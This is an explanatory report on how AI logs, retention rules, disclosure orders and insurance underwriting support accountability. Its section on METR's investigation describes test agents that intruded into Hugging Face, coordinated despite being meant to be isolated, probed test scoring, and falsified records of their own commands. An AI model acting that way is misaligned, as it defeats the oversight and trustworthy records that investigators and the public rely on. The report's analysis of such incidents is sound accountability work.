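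Under Article 9 of the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a million lines of log entries. Claimants may have to disclose evidence too, such as data from their own phones.

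Article 10 attaches a cost to missing evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Even after full disclosure, proof may be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what they allege is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

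Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses. A patient's doctor has set one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. The patient remembers entering a meal of 40 grams, which calls for 4 units, but the app recommends 14. The patient injects 14 units and is hospitalized with dangerously low blood sugar. The injection pen's record of the dose and the hospital file should together make the patient's claim plausible enough for a disclosure order.

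If the developer produces the log, the case may depend on the input it recorded. An input of 40 with an output of 14 would all but prove the defect. If the input was 140, the app calculated correctly and the patient mistyped, so the claim would probably fail unless the court thought a safe app would have flagged so large a meal.

If the developer has the log but refuses to produce it, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume that the defect caused the injury, because low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. The patient still has to prove the injury and its cost. The developer may try to rebut the presumptions with test results or expert opinion, though the withheld log would be the best evidence.

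The app may never have created a log. The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give a product without legally required recording equipment as an example of a broken safety requirement. So once Article 12 of the AI Act applies to the app, a court could presume the app defective if its developer did not build in logging. But if the app first went on sale in 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since, Article 12 does not apply. The patient would then have to find another law that required a log, or rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

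The hardest case is when the developer has lawfully deleted the log. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the person liable. If the developer deleted the log after six months and the patient sues after fourteen, the developer no longer has the evidence at its disposal. It can argue that it has neither failed to disclose evidence nor broken a safety requirement. The patient may still succeed by showing that a defect is likely, but no court has yet had the chance to decide how these provisions apply together.

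This gives developers some reason to keep logs for as short a time as the law allows, but the incentive is weaker than it looks, because a developer that deletes everything also deletes the entry showing that the patient typed 140. Deleting a log after learning of the accident would be even riskier, since the developer could hardly call the deletion routine. A company that expects its product to work well should want to keep the records, and its insurer might insist on it.

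The directive leaves out many of the people whom the AI Act's logs are meant to protect. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system cannot use it. The defendant is normally the manufacturer or, failing that, an importer or seller, so if a hospital holds the only log of a diagnostic system, Article 9 does not oblige it to produce that log in a patient's case against the developer. The patient then depends on national rules about evidence from third parties. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive, which included disclosure rules for fault-based claims, including those against deployers of high-risk systems.

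### Employment records in California

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five employees and to some firms that recruit for them. An employer must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after the record is created or the decision it concerns is made, whichever is later. This data includes the information the system received about an applicant, its output, and data used to customise it for that employer.

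California's retention period is well chosen, because a worker generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. Once a worker files a complaint, the employer has to keep the relevant records until the case is over. The EU's minimum is only six months, so a rejected applicant who took a year to suspect discrimination could find that the log had been deleted.

The applicant has no general right under these rules to inspect the data, but the department can demand it in an investigation and the applicant's lawyers can seek it in a lawsuit. There is no fixed fine for each missing record, but failing to keep the records is itself an unlawful practice that the department can pursue. A jury may also infer that evidence an employer deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. The rules apply only to records that exist, so an employer whose software stores just a final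 score has little to keep.

### Data storage and crash reports for automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that can keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant attention from the driver. Countries that apply it approve such a system only if the car has a data storage system for automated driving. This device records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a time, a date and, where relevant, a reason.

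The required records are mainly meant to establish whether the driver or the car was in control. They contain no camera images and would not explain why the car failed to recognise a pedestrian. The data must survive a severe crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard connection. The regulation sets no fixed retention period. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. A footnote gives one country's view that room for 2,500 entries would cover six months of use. A manufacturer that doesn't comply can lose its approval and therefore the right to sell cars with the system.

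The UN regulation lets national law decide who can access the recorded data. Germany's Road Traffic Act limits storage of similar data to six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. It also requires the car's owner to arrange for the data to go to a third party, such as an injured pedestrian, who needs them to pursue or defend a claim about that accident.

The US has a reporting duty instead. Under a 2021 standing order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system, was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, from one day to five. Companies report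 less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The amendment also removed the duty to report driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable consequence was a towed vehicle.

NHTSA publishes the reports as a data file that anyone can download, but a company can ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for. An outsider may learn that a crash happened but little about why. The civil penalty can reach about $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order doesn't specify what a car's computer must log or how long manufacturers must keep the data.

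### Whether these duties create accountability

A record-keeping law can impose a duty to create a log, keep it, disclose it to the person harmed, or report the harm to an authority. None of these laws imposes all four duties.

| Law | Create a log | Keep records | Disclose to the injured person | Report harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs at least six months, documents ten years | No | Yes |
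| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | Yes, by court order | No |
| California employment rules | No | Four years | Only through ordinary litigation | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | No fixed period | Left to national law | No |
| US crash-reporting order | No | No | No, but NHTSA publishes part of each report | Yes |

A duty to create and keep logs produces evidence for what Bovens calls the forum, such as a court or regulator, but doesn't itself grant access to the logs. The AI Act gives access mainly to authorities, which can demand logs from developers. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, and data protection law may entitle them to copies of their own data, but neither gives them a right to the full logs. By contrast, the crash-reporting order gets information to NHTSA quickly, but the first account comes from the company,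 and the order itself doesn't guarantee a log to check it against.

The EU's AI Act and product liability directive together come closest to both requiring a record and letting an injured person use it. For a medical device under Annex I, the Act will require a log, and the directive will let an injured patient obtain it or benefit if it is missing. This will apply only from August 2028, and only to newly marketed or significantly changed products and the kinds of damage the directive covers. For the rejected job applicant, the EU will require a log but may allow it to be deleted after six months, while California requires the employer to keep, for four years, whatever data exist.

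The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a new power to order companies to retain data and documents, which could help prevent early deletion. The Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities generally remain responsible for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices. The Office can also enter a company's premises and copy its records, and a company that refuses an inspection can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. A retention order can't recover a log that the company has already deleted, so a victim has to complain to the Office quickly.

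The European Union also lets the Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to prevent it from giving a log to someone suing for compensation. But the Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and the main content of the decision, so a rejected job applicant could at least learn that a hiring system lacked the required logging.

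## Why records are missing, withheld or incomplete when they are needed

Even where the law requires a log, the company being sued usually holds it and knows better than the injured person where to look. The log may also be full of other people's private conversations, or too long for an outsider to read. Staff may avoid creating records that they expect to count against them.

### When the defendant holds the record

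On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

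In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs, Angulo and the Benavides family, asked for what Tesla calls a snapshot, a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can turn it into a video of what the car was detecting and planning. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts the search for it. The plaintiffs began asking in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and some log data but no snapshot under either of the identifiers it used to index such files, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along.

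Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the data were nearly lost. As was routine, the car had marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for help, and a technician gave him files described as corrupted. Years later, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs warned that this could start a software update and put the data at risk. The plaintiffs instead hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who worked from a copy of the computer's contents and found the key data within minutes.

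The resulting video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, or 91 feet per second, those distances correspond to roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because they showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The snapshot let the two sides argue about what the car should have done instead of what it had detected, though it didn't decide the case by itself.

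The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025. She found negligence but not enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data, and the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for the search and related testing, including lawyers' and experts' fees. The EU's new directive appears stricter because the court would presume a defect, but neither rule helps a claimant who never learns that the evidence exists.

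In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, which Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) breaks down into $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation that supports Tesla in the case, argues that the punitive damages are unlawful because the company followed industry standards and the driver was mainly at fault.

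It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to the award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted the plaintiffs' criticisms that Autopilot's design let drivers use it on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. It mentions the alleged deletion in connection with the punitive damages. Tesla called the data dispute an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

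### Conversation logs contain other people's secrets

Unlike the data a car records in a crash, which mostly concerns that car, a chatbot's logs may contain millions of people's questions about their health, marriages and jobs. A lawsuit between two companies can affect all of those people.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had used its journalism without permission to train ChatGPT. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. Her concern was reasonable, because someone who had used a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall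 might well delete the chat.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and it argued that keeping every chat indefinitely was "vastly overbroad" and broke its promises to users. The company had its own interest in the outcome, since the logs might help its opponents, but the objection was serious. Some users tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the case, according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*.

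OpenAI stored the chats separately under a legal hold (an instruction to keep material for a legal case) and restricted access to a small, audited team. It did not have to publish the chats or send them all to the Times. These limits reduced the risk to users but did not remove it, because people who had deleted a conversation could no longer rely on it being gone.

The two sides reached an agreement in October 2025. Wang's order, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve logs "on a going forward basis" as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI described the saved data as limited and dating from April to September 2025.

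Wang also refused a demand for logs. In September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the user logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times uses. She found the logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the law firm Duane Morris sees a chance for companies to propose proportionate, privacy-conscious ways of sharing such data.

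### Zero data retention and the duty to collect less

The order also left out customers with a "zero data retention" contract. Under such a contract, OpenAI logs neither what the customer sends nor the model's answer, so there are no records for a court to order it to keep.

These contracts make sense for a hospital or a law firm, because every extra copy of a confidential document could leak. But they mean that only the deployer can have a record. Suppose a clinic's software sends a patient's notes to a model and saves only the summary that comes back. If the summary omits an allergy, nobody can check exactly what the model received. The EU's AI Act would not require the developer to keep a copy, since its log-keeping duties apply only to logs under a company's control. In the Florida case, by contrast, the plaintiffs could show that Tesla was wrong because the snapshot had been stored both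 in the car and on the company's servers.

Like these contracts, data protection law encourages companies to keep fewer records. Chappidi and colleagues name three principles common to many countries: a company should collect personal data only for a specific purpose, collect no more than that purpose needs, and keep the data no longer than necessary. Yet a company that is unsure what an investigator will ask for has an incentive to record everything. One practitioner surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues believed that the EU's data protection regulation, among other rules, required "endless retention of business activity records".

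Deleting data to protect privacy can also hide unfair treatment. Chappidi and colleagues cite the British case of *Bridges*, about a police force that used face recognition. The system deleted the images of people it did not match to a watch list, which protected those people but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups, such as women or black people, an auditor needs data on the people it did not flag as well as those it did. The AI Act's minimum log for such systems has the same weakness.

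A company can meet both aims if it decides in advance what its records need to show. It might keep the model version, the score and the human decision for years, but the full text of a conversation for only weeks. But some disputes, like the one over the clinic's summary, depend on the full text.

### A complete record still needs a competent reader

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the records behind its findings.

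The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

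For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then revised their report substantially. For example, they had thought a recurring word on the board referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

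METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. To check how complete its evidence was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated from this that its evidence covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

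METR could not be sure that the records were accurate. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made it look as though it had run a different command. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Hash chaining would not have exposed false entries of either kind, because they were false when first recorded. METR also could not rule out that agents had later edited the board or their own transcripts, though it saw no successful attempt.

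The three investigators could not read all of this in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also among the models that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators, although they noticed no lying. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. An injured person's lawyer who received the same files would rarely have such a budget.

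OpenAI also had considerable control over the investigation. The seven questions METR agreed to answer did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or how well the company had conducted its own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR took no payment, and stated at the start of its report that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions apart from those noted in the text. It also admitted that, while drafting, it had kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly for them.

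That admission is to METR's credit, but it shows why investigators should not depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of US air-crash investigators, by law if companies would not grant it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a milder proposal from METR, that companies should log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

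### When writing something down carries a risk

Chappidi and colleagues argue that record keeping changes the work it is supposed to describe, building on what Philip Agre called "capture" in 1993. Before a computer can track an activity, an organisation has to divide it into units that the computer can register and get people to work in those units. People then adapt to what the computer registers. When employers began counting office visits by badge, some employees began "coffee badging", or badging in briefly and then leaving. The badge records were still accurate, but they had become a poor guide to who was working in the office. Amazon responded to the practice by requiring visits to last at least two hours.

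The same could happen to the records of human oversight that the AI Act encourages. If a hospital counts how often its doctors override an AI system, a doctor may start to override it now and then for appearance's sake.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. 87% said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58% said that record keeping had changed the organisation, in most cases for the better. Some employees had become more careful. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. One respondent spoke of an "Orwellian feeling", and almost half (47%) said that the records were also used to monitor or improve staff performance,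 which helps to explain the resistance.

The survey shows that evasion happens but not how common it is. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their colleagues' behaviour from memory. The 23 respondents each reported at least some evasion, but this does not mean that 23% of employees evade. Nobody compared the records with what had happened. Still, the finding suggests that gaps in a record may not be random, and that an organisation should be cautious about using safety logs to judge its staff.

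Companies have a similar incentive to avoid written records. If an engineer writes a memo about an agent that ignored its instructions, colleagues can fix the fault, but a regulator or a claimant's lawyer may later use the memo to show that the company knew about it. It is safer for the company to discuss the problem by phone. Reporting an incident to the government is riskier still, because it gives the evidence directly to a body that can punish the company.

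President Trump's AI task force tried to address this problem on 12 November 2026. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials thought that the existing standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. The account comes from one unnamed official at a private meeting. The advice concerns agencies' own enforcement and would not by itself stop an injured person from suing.

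The best argument for such protection is that a regulator can't act on an incident it never hears about. One company's early report could let others fix the same fault before it harms anyone, which may do more good than a fine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. The paper credits the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths. But the data came from claims already settled or decided, so the example supports sharing information more clearly than it supports immunity.

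A company that can escape enforcement by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it, which is one argument against such protection. The company also writes the report, and may describe a serious failure as a minor one. Bovens's definition of accountability requires at least the possibility of a sanction, and a blanket promise of leniency removes much of that possibility. There is no evidence yet on whether the task force's advice has led to more reports.

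A narrower arrangement would avoid some of these problems. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for others, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Companies would have to report the worst cases and would have little to fear from reporting a near miss. A legislature could also bar an agency from using a company's own report as evidence against it, while still letting the agency penalise the conduct on the basis of logs and witnesses. Under either rule, someone would have to define "severe", and companies would have an incentive to classify incidents just below that threshold.

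### Custody, access and retention

The plaintiffs in Florida succeeded because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. A rule could require companies to deposit certain records with an independent custodian, so that preservation does not depend on chance. This would suit crash data, which are compact and contain little about anyone outside the accident. It would suit chatbot conversations much less, because they could then leak from the custodian as well as from the company. For conversations, a company could deposit only the hashes, but these could not replace a lost log. The custodian can hold only what the company sends, so a neutral expert may still need access to the original device.

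Sealed storage, like OpenAI's for the preserved chats, limits who can read a record during a dispute and protects users from curious employees and the opposing side. But OpenAI was both the custodian and the defendant, so sealing did not address the problem in the Tesla case, where the company failed to find its own data. An outside audit of the store would be a modest improvement.

Under tiered access, some people see more than others. METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts on the premises, while the public got a report with some passages paraphrased. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and scrutiny as long as someone other than the company, such as a court in a lawsuit, decides what to remove. In a voluntary investigation, a statement like METR's about how important the redactions were is a useful second best, though readers have to trust the investigator. Trout and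 colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give a company a financial reason to give an expert access.

Deleting records quickly by default, and imposing a legal hold when a dispute arises, protects privacy while keeping little data. OpenAI's 30-day deletion works this way. However, records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. The Benavides family sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and two more years passed before the request for the snapshot. Under a 30-day rule, the data would have been gone by then unless the crash itself had triggered a hold. The German storage rule for automated cars works in a similar way.

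An automatic trigger works only for harm that a machine or a bystander can notice at once. A rejected job applicant may suspect nothing for months, so records of decisions about people need to be kept for a long fixed period, like California's. If the developer has agreed to retain nothing, the deployer has to keep those records itself.

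## How an insurer assesses and prices an AI system

Suppose a company that sells tax software has added a chatbot to answer customers' questions. It applies for liability insurance in case a wrong answer costs a customer money. The insurer's underwriter, who decides whom to cover and at what price, has to predict how often that will happen, even though the chatbot may have been running for only a few months.

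*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Cristian Trout and colleagues, describes how an underwriter could assess and price an AI system. Trout, the lead author, and several co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI standards and insurance. Other co-authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Much of the paper recommends what underwriters should do, and Trout and colleagues suspect that many insurers do not yet ask their customers about AI at all.

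### Questionnaire, audit and tests

The application form starts with ordinary questions about revenue, sector and customers. Trout and colleagues would add questions about whether the system deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its task is, and how closely people supervise it. The tax chatbot only gives advice, so a customer has a chance to notice a mistake. If it could also file returns, a wrong answer could reach the tax office before anyone read it.

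Insurers may come to find an answer such as "a person approves every transaction" less reassuring. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that human safeguards lose effectiveness when agents transact on their own, and that this could change both underwriting and pricing.

The underwriter should also ask about the people in charge. One suggestion is to see whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". This rule allows an agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, look up customer files and send them to the attacker.

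Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe the company on only one day of the year. An audit checks the answers against evidence, such as the history of model versions, past incidents, and how often staff override the system. A company that keeps the records described earlier can supply most of this evidence quickly.

The insurer can then test the system or have someone else test it. Benchmarks ask many models the same standard questions, so the insurer can compare models easily but learns little about one company's product. A performance evaluation imitates the product's real work, in this case with a few thousand typical tax questions. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by tricking it into revealing another customer's income. In chaos testing, they introduce a fault, such as corrupted output from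 one agent, to see whether the rest of the system keeps it from spreading. How much the insurer can learn from any of these tests depends on how much access the applicant allows.

### From expected loss to premium

Trout and colleagues combine the results in a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

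Severity is the average cost of a claim, exposure measures how much the company uses the system, and probability is the chance of a claim per unit of use. The system and sector factors adjust the price for features that affect risk but are hard to measure directly. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one fault affects many policyholders at once. The figures below for the tax chatbot are invented.

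| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 conversations a year | The company's own count |
| Probability | 0.2% × 1/50 | Two conversations in 1,000 contain a harmful error, and one error in 50 leads to a claim |
| Severity | $3,000 | Tax penalties, interest and legal costs |
| System factor | 0.8 | The chatbot advises but cannot file a return |
| Sector factor | 1.25 | Mistakes about tax cost more than mistakes about, say, opening hours |
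| Accumulation loading | 1.2 | Many other policyholders use the same foundation model |
| Profit margin | 10% | The insurer's choice |

The chatbot makes 2,000 harmful errors a year, which lead to 40 claims and an expected loss of $120,000. The system and sector factors happen to cancel out. The accumulation loading raises the figure to $144,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $160,000, or 16 cents per conversation.

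The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses, such as staff, brokers' commissions and the cost of handling claims. If expenses and profit together made up 30% of the premium, the price would be about $206,000.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, mistakes in estimating them compound. If the error rate, the share of errors leading to claims and the cost per claim were each 50% higher than estimated, losses would be $405,000, more than three times the estimate.

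An average severity can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one claim in 1,000 costs $1 million instead of $3,000. The average claim then costs about $4,000, and the premium should rise by a third. But at 40 claims a year, a $1 million claim would occur about once in 25 years, so the company's record would almost certainly not include one. Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to estimate how bad the worst cases could be. This is sensible, although red teaming can miss severe failures.

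### Tests in place of a loss history

A car insurer can estimate the probability of a claim from millions of past ones. AI insurers have few past claims, and those mostly concern systems that developers have since replaced. Trout and colleagues therefore propose using performance evaluations in place of loss data. An evaluation measures the current version of the applicant's system. An industry average would give the same risk estimate to two chatbots built on the same foundation model, even if their safeguards were very different.

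They also point out that nuclear insurers were already pricing risk accurately in the 1970s with very little data. This is some evidence that insurers can use engineering knowledge in place of a loss history, but reactor designs change much more slowly than chatbot designs.

The number of tests limits what an insurer can learn from them. Suppose the tax chatbot completes 3,000 independent tests without a harmful error. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the insurer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would still make 1,000 harmful errors a year and cause 20 claims costing $60,000.

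The premium calculation assumed a failure rate of 0.2%, the estimate an insurer would make after six failures in 3,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 0.07% to 0.44%, and premiums at those two rates would be roughly $60,000 and $350,000. The rates of rare failures are even harder to estimate, because ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

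These calculations also require the tests to be independent. If the tester produced 3,000 questions by rewording 30 questions 100 times each, the results might provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

Test conditions also differ from real use, where customers leave out important facts, change the subject and misunderstand replies. Trout and colleagues note that a system may refuse an improper request at first but give in by the tenth message, so short tests can miss failures that occur in long conversations.

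If 5% of red teaming attacks succeed, the insurer can't simply put 5% into the formula as a probability. That figure depends on which attacks the testers chose to try, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Tests can't supply the other two estimates. Trout and colleagues would estimate severity from comparable human mistakes, since bad financial advice from a chatbot creates much the same legal exposure as bad advice from an employee. The share of errors that lead to claims is harder to estimate this way. It depends on whether customers notice the mistake and think it worth pursuing, and a lawyer may find it easier to organise a joint claim when one chatbot has given thousands of people the same wrong answer.

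### AIUC-1 and a policy based on a certificate

Testing every applicant from scratch is expensive, so insurers would like to rely on a certificate. AIUC created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents used in business, partly for this purpose. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists its six principles as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Accountability includes audit trails and logging. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, certification combines adversarial testing with an audit. AIUC conducts the technical tests, and BSI audits the applicant's policies, processes and operational controls.

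ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, takes a different approach. Trout and colleagues compare the two, along with two other frameworks.

| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 2023 | 2025 |
| Subject | How an organisation manages machine learning of any kind | Systems built on language models, especially agents |
| Technical detail | High-level principles | Specific safeguards |
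| Tests | Required, with no pass mark | Required every quarter, with minimum scores |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every quarter |

For example, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards against hallucinations, or invented answers, such as a filter that checks answers against source documents, and requires passing outside tests to get the certificate. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Its closest requirement is that an organisation define and document how it verifies and validates its systems.

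A company could therefore be certified under ISO 42001 and still have a tax chatbot that often invents deductions, provided it had managed and documented its testing properly. AIUC-1 is more useful to an underwriter because it produces scores, but it is more burdensome and its requirements keep changing. It also has no controls for the suppliers of cloud computing and foundation models, so the certificate does not cover services that many policyholders share. The people who made this comparison have a stake in AIUC-1, which they disclose. They say they judged each standard by its published text and on the same criteria.

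At least one insurer has issued a policy based on such a certificate. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with AIUC-1-backed insurance for voice agents. Its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs gives an agent's false statement to a customer as an example of an insurable risk. But it doesn't name the insurer, give the policy's limit or price, or say how many tests the agents failed, so an outsider can't tell how much risk the insurer accepted.

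The tests average about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed all 417 in one category, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.7%, assuming the tests were independent and typical of real use. The tests were adversarial simulations, so this figure is only an illustration. Customers have also built more than three million agents on the platform, with different instructions and tools. ElevenLabs says that these agents start up to 75% of the way to their own certificates, and that one customer finished in four weeks.

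AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible, while the applicant chooses its own auditor. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, defended outside testing to Fortune (2025), saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is independent of the companies it tests, but it has a commercial interest in seeing them pass.

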